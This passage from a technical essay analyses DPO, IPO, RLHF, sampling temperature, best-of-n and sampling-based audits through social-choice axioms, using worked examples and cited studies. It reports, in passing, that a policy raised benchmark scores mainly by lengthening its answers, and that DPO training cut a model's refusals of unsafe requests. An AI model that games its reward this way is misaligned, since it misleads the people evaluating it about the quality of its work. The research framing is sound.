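That matters because developers usually collect one label per pair. If a randomly drawn member of the original five labels each pair, DPO trained to convergence always returns a in 36% of cases and always returns b in 40%. In the other 24%, the labels form a cycle and DPO returns the reference model unchanged. The penalty strength doesn't change these outcomes. A dataset with a single labelled pair per prompt doesn't meet Ford's condition at any prompt.

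Azar and colleagues confirmed the effect in small simulations. With three outputs and one label per pair, and with labels that formed a consistent order, DPO converged to always returning the top output at every penalty strength they tried. They also simulated 1,000 random comparisons among 1,000 outputs that annotators liked equally, with a uniform reference model. The right policy is uniform, but at the weaker penalties DPO pushed outputs that had lost all their comparisons down to probabilities around e^−57.

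RLHF has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues suggest that it does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, whereas DPO has no reward model to regularise. A developer using DPO can stop training early, but then the policy depends on when training stopped.

### Outputs that nobody compared

Ford's condition also fails if an output appears in no comparison, and then many policies minimize the loss equally well. Suppose the developer collects comparisons only between a and b, and 60% of annotators prefer a. The DPO loss at β = 1 reaches its minimum whenever the policy makes a three times as likely as b, which is the reference odds of 2 multiplied by the vote odds of 1.5. Probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for a, b and c meet this condition, but so do 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, which make the model return c almost every time. Azar and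 colleagues give a similar example for their own loss, in which infinitely many policies are equally good.

A reward model would have scored c, because a neural network returns a number for any text. No comparison included c, so the score might be poor. But the second stage of RLHF applies the KL penalty to every output the policy produces, so at β = 1 an error of 1 in c's reward changes its odds against the others by only a factor of e. The DPO loss includes the reference model's probabilities only for outputs in the comparisons, so nothing in it ties c's probability to the original 10%.

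The probability of c therefore depends on the training procedure. If gradient descent starts at the reference model and adjusts a separate logit (an unnormalised log-probability) for each output, c's logit never moves, and training ends with probabilities of 0.680, 0.227 and 0.093. RLHF would give the same policy if c's reward lay exactly halfway between a's and b's. This is a sensible default, but it depends on the starting point and on each output having its own logit, and a real language model doesn't have separate logits for its responses.

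### IPO: Borda scores as rewards

To make the penalty work again, Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the win rate itself. Let B(y) be y's Borda score against the comparison pool, with an output drawn against itself counting as a tie. IPO looks for the policy that maximises

Σ_y π(y) · B(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the usual objective with B as the reward, so the solution is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(B(y)/β). (Azar and colleagues write τ for the penalty strength.)

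Training on this directly would require estimating B. Azar and colleagues avoid that with a regression. For a comparison that y won against z, let h be log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(z)/π_ref(z)), which is how much training has raised y's log-odds against z. The IPO loss is the squared distance between h and 1/(2β). Labels favoring y pull h toward this target and labels favoring z pull it toward −1/(2β), so a pair on which a share p of annotators prefer y has an average target of (p − ½)/β. The policy can't hit every pair's target, because h is a difference between one number for y and one for z. When every pair comes up equally often, the least-squares fit gives each output the average of its own targets, which is (B(y) − ½)/β, so it recovers B from the pairwise labels without estimating it first.

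For the five annotators B is 0.567 for a, 0.633 for b and 0.3 for c.

| β | DPO: a, b, c | IPO: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.579, 0.393, 0.028 | 0.602, 0.322, 0.077 |
| 0.25 | 0.371, 0.629, 0.0004 | 0.585, 0.382, 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.09, 0.91, below 0.000001 | 0.504, 0.491, 0.006 |

IPO at β = 0.25 nearly matches DPO at β = 1. When opinion is almost evenly divided, the logistic curve has a slope of about 1/4, so Bradley–Terry rewards differ by about four times as much as Borda scores. Comparing the two methods at the same β mostly shows this difference in scale.

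DPO and IPO differ most near unanimity. Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so IPO can never change the odds between two outputs by more than a factor of exp(1/β). In the earlier electorate, where all five annotators rank c last, DPO gives c zero probability and IPO at β = 0.25 gives it 1.4%. A strict test of ex post efficiency would thus fail IPO and pass DPO, even though Azar and colleagues designed IPO to avoid such zero probabilities.

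The implicit rewards of DPO and IPO rank the outputs in the same order, since both follow the Borda score, and IPO also fails the majority axiom. Azar and colleagues report one simulation that seems to contradict this. With four outputs and β = 0.1, IPO put the most probability on the fourth output, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO put the most on the first, which beats the second 99% of the time and loses to the other two. Azar and colleagues attribute the difference to the lopsided 99% contest. But the fourth output has the highest Borda score (0.69 against 0.50), and with a uniform reference model and equally frequent pairs, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives it the most probability. The DPO result probably came from the sampled comparisons or from the optimisation.

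### Annotators who disagree in strength

Shirali and colleagues ask how DPO behaves when a population contains types of people with different rewards. Within each type, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their benchmark is the policy trained on the average reward across types, and the Borda order can differ from the order given by that average.

In their simplest example, two equally common types compare two responses. Type A gives them rewards of 6 and 1, and type B gives them 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average reward (5 against 4.5) and wins about 50.2% of comparisons, so DPO ranks it first. Now add a third response with a reward of 2 for both types, which neither type likes best. The average rewards of the first two haven't changed, but the first beats the third 86% of the time, while the second beats it only 63% of the time because type A prefers the third to the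 second. The Borda scores are now 0.62 for the first response and 0.55 for the second, so their order reverses.

This is another failure of Arrow's independence condition, and it affects the trained policy. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the DPO policy produces the first two responses almost equally often before the third is added. Afterwards it produces the first 50% of the time, the second 36% and the third 14%. At β = 0.1, the odds of the first against the second after the addition would be about 24 to 1.

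Changing the pool without adding anything can have the same effect. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option came up in comparisons could alter the Borda order for 20% of the questions and the top choice for 136. For half of the orders that could change, shifting less than 23% of the pool was enough.

They also show DPO favouring a mediocre option. One type of person strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third mildly prefers medium ones. The average reward ranks medium last, but DPO ranks it first. However, medium beats each rival only 50.3% of the time, and a medium summary may be a decent compromise. Using the average reward as the benchmark is also open to question, because it measures how much people care by how consistently they choose, so a decisive person counts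 for more than a hesitant one.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons. Their remedies all use some information about who labelled what.

The simplest approach keeps the DPO loss and adds a correction. DPO goes wrong because it models the win rate as the logistic function of the average reward gap, when the observed win rate is the average of the logistic function applied to each person's gap. The two differ by an amount that depends mainly on how much the gap varies from person to person. A developer can estimate this variance from pairs of comparisons made by the same annotator, without knowing anything else about them. In a simulation, the correction moved the policy towards the best one.

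If every type labels every pair, training only on the pairs where all types agree and multiplying the implicit reward gap by the number of types gives an exact solution. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one person prefers y to z are exp of that person's reward gap. The odds of everybody picking y rather than everybody picking z are the product of the individual odds, which is exp of the summed gaps. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that finds the right policy must discard every pair on which types disagree.

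The filter would fail on the five-annotator electorate, whose members have fixed rankings and agree only that b is better than c. It would remove every comparison that involves a, leaving a's probability undetermined, and the remaining comparisons would drive c's probability to zero. The method depends on people choosing with enough randomness that every pair sometimes gets a unanimous vote in each direction.

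The third remedy trains a separate reward model for each type, averages them, and relabels the data with the average before running DPO. This uses all the comparisons but requires the reward models that DPO was meant to avoid.

### What trained networks do

A real policy can't represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) observes that a parametric policy can express only a subset of all rewards as implicit rewards, so the best Bradley–Terry reward may have no matching policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO when rewards are linear in one set of features and log-probabilities are linear in another. With n comparisons, RLHF's error shrinks roughly as √(d_R/n) and DPO's as d_P/(βn), where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. The two methods thus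 reach different policies from the same data.

In an experiment with Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues relabelled a standard dataset with three simulated annotator types who cared only about length, then trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same anonymous labels. The reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO's implicit reward on 67.4%. With the unanimity filter, the figures were 93.9% and 71.7%. In theory the reward model and DPO's implicit reward should be the same, but they differed substantially here, so a proof about Bradley–Terry rewards is weak evidence about the implicit reward of a trained network.

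The policy can also drift in a way that comparisons don't reveal. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which DPO training lowers the probability of the preferred responses. This can happen because the loss still falls if the rejected response's probability drops by a larger factor. The researchers trained three small models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. In every run, the preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point. The largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.03, came when they trained Llama-3-8B to answer "Yes" rather than "No", but the probability moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose.

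Razin and colleagues trace this to the geometry of the network, which computes a word's logit by multiplying an internal state by a vector for that word. In a simplified one-dimensional example, suppose the vectors are −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes", and the state starts at −1. The model then says "Never" 71% of the time, "No" 26% and "Yes" 4%. Raising the probability of "No" relative to "Never" requires increasing the state. At +1, the model says "Never" 4% of the time, "No" 11% and "Yes" 84%.

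At β = 1, the implicit reward of "No" is now 2 higher than that of "Never", so this policy passes a Pareto test on the only pair compared. But "Yes", which received no votes, has the highest implicit reward, 3.2. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 2.5, which is a large penalty in RLHF's objective but does not appear in the DPO loss. A reward model built on a similar network might also score "Yes" too highly, but a developer could find that error by scoring the word.

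The displacement can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to compliant answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the highest likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses also drop sharply on test data after DPO. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement in their one-word experiments when they replaced the DPO loss with IPO's.

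Displacement is worst when the two responses in a pair have similar internal representations, so they scored each pair for that similarity and removed the highest-scoring ones. This prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding a term to the loss function that rewards the preferred responses directly.

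## Does the way outputs are sampled change the verdict, and how can a sampled model be audited?

RLHF, DPO and Nash games all produce a set of probabilities, and someone still has to decide how to sample responses from them. The most common control is the temperature T. At T = 1 the model follows its own probabilities, lower values favour outputs that were already likely, and at T = 0 the model always takes the most likely option. Users receive the sampled responses, so the deployed product can fail an axiom that the policy satisfies.

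### Temperature on whole outputs

Suppose the deployer applies the temperature to complete outputs, raising each output's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Putting in the closed form for the KL-penalised policy gives

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y)/(βT))

Sampling at a temperature T below 1 has the same effect on the reward term as training with a penalty strength of βT. But it also sharpens the reference model's probabilities, which lowering β does not change.

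Lowering the sampling temperature and lowering β have different effects for the five annotators, three of whom rank the outputs a, b, c and two b, c, a. Sampling the β = 1 policy at T = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.684 for a, 0.315 for b and 0.002 for c. Training with β = 0.5 and sampling at T = 1 gives 0.517, 0.476 and 0.007. Both changes remove most of the probability of c, which all five annotators rank below b. But the lower temperature moves the policy towards a, the Condorcet winner, while the lower β moves it towards b, the output with the highest reward.

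At T = 0 the model returns the output y that maximizes r(y) + β·log π_ref(y), where r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model's distribution. That output is a when β = 1 and b when β is below about 0.44.

This electorate makes low temperatures look better than they are, because the reference model happens to favour the majority's choice. If the reference model instead produced a and b 10% of the time each and c 80%, training at β = 1 would cut c to about 50%. Sampling at T = 0 would then return c every time, even though all five annotators prefer b to c.

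Applying temperature to whole outputs never changes the order of their probabilities, so the verdict on a condition that concerns only that order, such as requiring a Condorcet winner to be the most likely output, is the same at every T above zero. The verdict on a condition about the size of the probabilities can depend on T. For example, the lie that worked on the β = 1 policy, in which one majority annotator reports a, c, b, raises a's probability by 6 points at T = 1 and by 11 at T = 0.5.

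A temperature other than 1 also distorts the comparison between the policy and the reference model. At T = 0.5, users see a 1.14 times as often as the reference model wrote it, and b 1.05 times as often. An auditor who took those ratios for the effect of training would conclude that the annotators had pushed the model towards a, when training lowered a's probability. The reversal can be larger. If 60% of annotators prefer the first of two outputs and the reference model writes the second nine times as often, training at β = 1 raises the first from 10% to 14%. Sampling at T = 0.5 then cuts it to 2.7%, well below the reference model's 10%.

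Paraphrases can also affect an answer's total probability. At T = 1, b's total is 30% whether the reference model puts it all on one wording or splits it into 20% and 10% across two. At T = 0.5, the split lowers b's total from 0.315 to 0.203, because sampling squares each wording's probability before renormalising, and 0.2² + 0.1² is less than 0.3². A low temperature therefore favours an answer with one standard wording over an answer that can be phrased in many ways.

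Slocum and colleagues derived the same formula for Soft Preference Learning, with their entropy weight α equal to βT. Setting α to 2β should therefore have the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 2, yet they found that it damaged the model's stories less than the higher temperature did. A likely reason is that real systems apply temperature to each token rather than to the whole output.

### Temperature on one token at a time

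In a real system, temperature acts separately on each token the model chooses. According to *Power-SMC* (2026), this differs from sharpening the distribution over whole outputs because temperature rescales the probabilities at every step, whereas sharpening rescales them once, over all complete responses.

Suppose a model writes two-token outputs. It starts with token X 60% of the time and then picks one of two continuations with equal probability, so each of those outputs has probability 0.3. The other 40% of the time it starts with token Y, which has only one continuation.

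| Output | T = 1 | T = 0.5 on whole outputs | T = 0.5 on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, first continuation | 0.30 | 0.265 | 0.346 |
| X, second continuation | 0.30 | 0.265 | 0.346 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.471 | 0.308 |

The same temperature makes the Y output more likely under one method and less likely under the other. Greedy decoding, which is T = 0 applied token by token, starts with X because 0.6 is more than 0.4. It then returns one of the two outputs that each have probability 0.3, so it never returns the Y output, which is the most likely at 0.4.

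If every annotator prefers the Y output to the other two, sharpening the distribution over whole outputs brings the model closer to ex post efficiency, while lowering the token-level temperature moves it further away. Greedy decoding then always returns a Pareto-dominated output. But if the two X outputs are instead wordings of one answer, that answer has 60% of the probability, and greedy decoding finds it while a search for the single likeliest output does not. The better method therefore depends on what the outputs mean, which neither calculation takes into account.

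Research on sampling has already described the discrepancy between token-level and whole-output temperature. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the token-level version myopic and notes that it need not find the most probable output even as T goes to zero. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that token-level temperature favours tokens that lead to many unlikely completions, while whole-output sharpening favours tokens that lead to a few likely ones. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the two coincide only if the per-step rescaling factors multiply to the same number for every response, which they generally don't.

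A different paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), proves that applying a temperature to whole outputs and applying it to each token can give almost disjoint distributions, even for outputs of two tokens. For example, if the 60% that starts with X were spread over a thousand equally likely continuations, a temperature of 0.1 on whole outputs would return the Y output almost every time. The same temperature on each token would return it less than 2% of the time.

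A deployer can't easily switch to the whole-output version. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that choosing the next token correctly requires information about everything that could follow each candidate. *Power-SMC* approximates the whole-output distribution by drawing tokens from a simpler one and correcting with weights at each step. Even accurate sampling may not help, since *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) is about cases where this kind of sharpening fails.

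Axiom tests can use the closed form to describe a deployed model only at T = 1. At any other temperature, the odds between two responses also depend on where their wordings diverge, which no annotator expressed a preference about.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward without training the policy. The deployer draws n responses from a model, usually the reference model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest scorer. With the usual reference model and n = 4, output c appears only if all four draws are c, which has probability 0.0001. Output b appears whenever at least one draw is b, which has probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.760. Output a has the remaining probability of 0.240.

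Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so any two reward functions that rank the outputs alike give the same lottery. The published proofs about reward rankings are therefore much more informative for best-of-n than for a KL-penalised policy. If the reward respects unanimity and everyone prefers y to z, best-of-n can return z only when none of the n draws is y. The probability of z is then at most (1 − π_ref(y))ⁿ, however small the reward gap. In the earlier hundred-output example, the gap between y and z was only 0.04, and training at β = 1 raised the odds of y against z by 4%. If the reference model writes each output equally often, best-of-100 returns y 63% of the time and z practically never.

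Population consistency carries over in the same way. If two groups' rewards rank the outputs in the same order, the merged group's reward does too, and all three groups get the same lottery.

The drawback is that tiny differences of opinion have large effects. Suppose the reference model writes two outputs equally often. When support for the first rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, best-of-4 raises its probability from 6% to 94%, while under the KL-penalised policy at β = 1 its probability matches its vote share and rises by only 0.2 points. Lying also becomes more advantageous. The false ballot a, c, b gives a and b equal reward. If ties are broken at random among the tied draws, a's probability rises from 0.240 to 0.667 and c's stays at 0.0001. The liar gains on any utility scale that fits her true ranking, whereas under the β = 1 policy lying also raised c's probability.

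Theoretical results suggest that best-of-n sampling is close to optimal. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that its output beats a response from the reference model with probability n/(n+1), at a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. No policy with the same divergence improves on that win probability by as much as one percentage point. These formulas work best for long responses that rarely repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the trade-off between win probability and divergence can be more favourable when there are few possible outputs, and gives an example in which the divergence levels off at log 2 as n grows.

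Those win rates count a win whenever the reward is higher. For the five annotators, best-of-4 beats the reference model 74% of the time by the reward's order, but 50.2% of the time by the annotators' actual votes. In the limit of large n, best-of-n always returns b, which wins 49% of the votes against the reference model, so the annotators would slightly prefer the reference model.

The table compares each sampling method with the β = 1 policy at T = 1. Temperatures apply to whole outputs. "Proportionality" means that a and b get probabilities equal to their shares of first choices, 60% and 40%.

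| Sampling | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Moves towards | Moves away from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, T = 1 | 0.579 | 0.393 | 0.028 | – | – |
| T = 2 | 0.489 | 0.403 | 0.107 | Strategy-proofness | Ex post efficiency, Condorcet consistency, proportionality |
| T = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.315 | 0.002 | Ex post efficiency, Condorcet consistency | Proportionality, strategy-proofness |
| T = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Meets ex post efficiency and Condorcet consistency here | Proportionality |
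| Best-of-4 from the reference | 0.240 | 0.760 | 0.0001 | Ex post efficiency | Condorcet consistency, proportionality, strategy-proofness |

A deployer who wants proportionality could also sample from several models. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of weighted reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that favour one matches the share of annotators who do. Each function trains its own policy, and a deployer can draw one policy at random for each request. For the five annotators, a function with weight 0.6 that ranks the outputs a, b, c and one with weight 0.4 that ranks them b, c, a together match every pair exactly. If policies were drawn by these weights and each nearly always returned its favourite, users would get a about 60% of the time and b about 40%,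 as under random dictatorship. But pairwise shares don't always determine first choices, so matching them doesn't guarantee proportionality.

### Auditing a model by sampling

Because sampling settings matter so much, an audit has to sample from the model as deployed, with the same temperature and any best-of-n step. An auditor who also wants to know what training changed needs separate samples from the trained and reference models, both at T = 1.

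The auditor then has to group the sampled responses by meaning. Two long responses are almost never identical, so without grouping every output has a probability near zero and no axiom about probabilities is worth testing. The choice of groups also limits which preferences the audit can take into account. If the auditor puts "no, because it is unsafe" and "no, because it is illegal" in one group, nobody's preference between the two reasons can count. Grouping is necessary even when testing a method that ignores exact copies. Maximal lotteries can still change when someone adds an approximate copy, however close it is, as Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey.

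Next the auditor asks people to compare the groups, showing them responses drawn at random from the two groups in each comparison. If the verdicts depend heavily on which responses people see, the groups are too broad. The number of people needed depends on the axiom. Just over 90 are enough to distinguish a 60% majority from a tie with 95% confidence, while a 51% majority takes about 9,600. A sample can never establish unanimity with certainty. If 300 randomly chosen people all prefer b to c, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the population disagrees. Because one mistaken answer would break strict unanimity, a practical audit needs a threshold such as 95% agreement, chosen before seeing the results.

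If a model produces a certain kind of response with probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent samples is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, so an auditor who sees no dominated outputs in 300 samples can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a dominated output is below about 1%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples.

On the β = 1 policy, 300 samples would contain about 174 of a, 118 of b and 8 of c. Eight occurrences of c give a 95% upper limit of about 4.8% on its probability, so the model would narrowly pass a test with a 5% tolerance. If the deployer had applied T = 0.5 to the distribution over whole outputs, 300 samples would contain no c about 62% of the time.

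Comparing two probabilities can take more samples. At β = 1, 300 samples would be enough to show that a is more likely than b. At β = 0.5, a's lead is only 4 percentage points, so the auditor would need roughly 2,200.

These figures are for one prompt. Finding no bad outputs in one sample from each of 300 randomly chosen prompts bounds their average rate across all prompts at 1%, but the model might still produce them every time on a particular prompt. An auditor who tests twenty dominated groups separately and wants to be 95% confident of all twenty 1% bounds needs about 600 samples. Counting an output from any of the groups as the same event avoids the extra samples and bounds the groups' total probability, which matters more to users. The grouping must also be accurate, because if it misfiles 1% of good responses as dominated, about three of 300 samples will be false cases and the audit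 can't establish a 1% bound.

A deterministic model is much easier to check. At T = 0, one response per prompt gives the whole lottery, and the strict axioms that require probabilities of exactly zero or one can be tested.

An audit like this can find a violation of ex post efficiency, Condorcet consistency or proportionality, because each concerns a single electorate. Anonymity, neutrality, population consistency and strategy-proofness compare outcomes under different ballots, so testing them means retraining the model on altered data. Even many such tests would cover only a few of the possible electorates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists two related problems as unsolved. One is how to certify that a learned voting rule meets an axiom, beyond testing it on finite samples. The other is how to make sure that the rule still meets the axiom when new candidates or groups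 of voters appear.

### Can reward-model scores stand in for the audit?

It would take much less work to test only the reward model and assume that a better reward produces a better policy. Developers already do something like this when they choose reward models by accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model agrees with a human label.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the assumption with a known true reward. They trained ten reward models on versions of one dataset with different numbers of labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each of the 90 pairs, they used the copy to improve a Llama 3 model and measured what share of the possible gain in true reward it achieved. The rank correlation between the copy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO,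 a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained on equally accurate rewards could still differ widely.

The stronger correlation for best-of-n fits the theory, since accuracy measures how a reward orders pairs of responses and best-of-n uses only that order. PPO depended more on whether the reward ranked the very best responses correctly. Wen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their PPO runs, so the gap between the two methods might differ with an ordinary penalty. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations only slightly.

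In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models label the same 8,000 prompts, each with 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained a copy of that model with DPO on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) cast 12,190 human votes on the trained copies and three unmodified models. The best measures of the reward models had a correlation of 0.77 with the resulting scores, and accuracy on human preferences was the best single predictor. Scores on RewardBench, the established benchmark, correlated negatively with the results. Four of the nine trained copies scored slightly below the model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error.

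With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is consistent with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers tried many measures before reporting it. The comparison also used only one base model and one training method. All the trained copies ran at a temperature of 0.2, so the voters judged sharpened versions of the policies.

Frick and colleagues also checked how well each reward model's ranking of 20 other language models matched the human ranking. The closeness of the match had almost no correlation with how well the trained policy did. Agreement on the overall order, which is what ranking axioms test, predicted the policy's performance less well than agreement on individual pairs did.

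Later studies report similar results. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark identified poor reward models, but policies trained with any reward model above a modest score did about equally well. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a small reward model raised a policy's benchmark scores mainly by making its answers longer. In *R-Align* (2026), the same policy kept improving when trained with one model but collapsed when trained with another that was similarly accurate as a judge.

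Researchers have tried to design better tests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights a reward model's mistakes by how much they would mislead training, since some mistakes are harmless or even helpful. The weighted scores usually predict the policy's quality better, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests rewards against individual users' criteria and claims a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks for both best-of-n and PPO.

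None of these studies tests a voting axiom. They measure quality with a single score, which leaves out the disagreement between annotators that the axioms are about. A policy could have an excellent average score and still ignore a 40% minority. So the evidence is indirect, but a reward that only roughly predicts average quality seems unlikely to reliably predict how a policy divides probability between a and b.

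### What researchers have measured so far

As of October 2026, no published audit seems to have grouped a full-size chatbot's ordinary responses by meaning, collected preferences over the groups and tested social-choice axioms on the resulting probabilities. The closest attempts used questions with one-word answers, which are trivial to group. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, measured how often small models named each of a few colours after training on simulated voters.

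The 2026 work on real preference data has mostly tested the reward. Nasipuri and colleagues, for example, list non-linear rewards and faster computation among their next steps, but not testing a trained policy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues considered defining their matching condition on the policies' probabilities, but chose the order of the rewards, partly because it was more tractable and partly because they believe that order largely determines how the policies behave.

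*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests axioms on a model's probabilities, but they are axioms for one person's choices, such as transitivity and a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. It reads the probabilities of short option labels from the model without sampling. One of its checks would be useful in any audit that uses multiple-choice questions. When a model is indifferent between two options, each label should get half the probability, and a departure from half suggests that the model favours a label or a position on the list.
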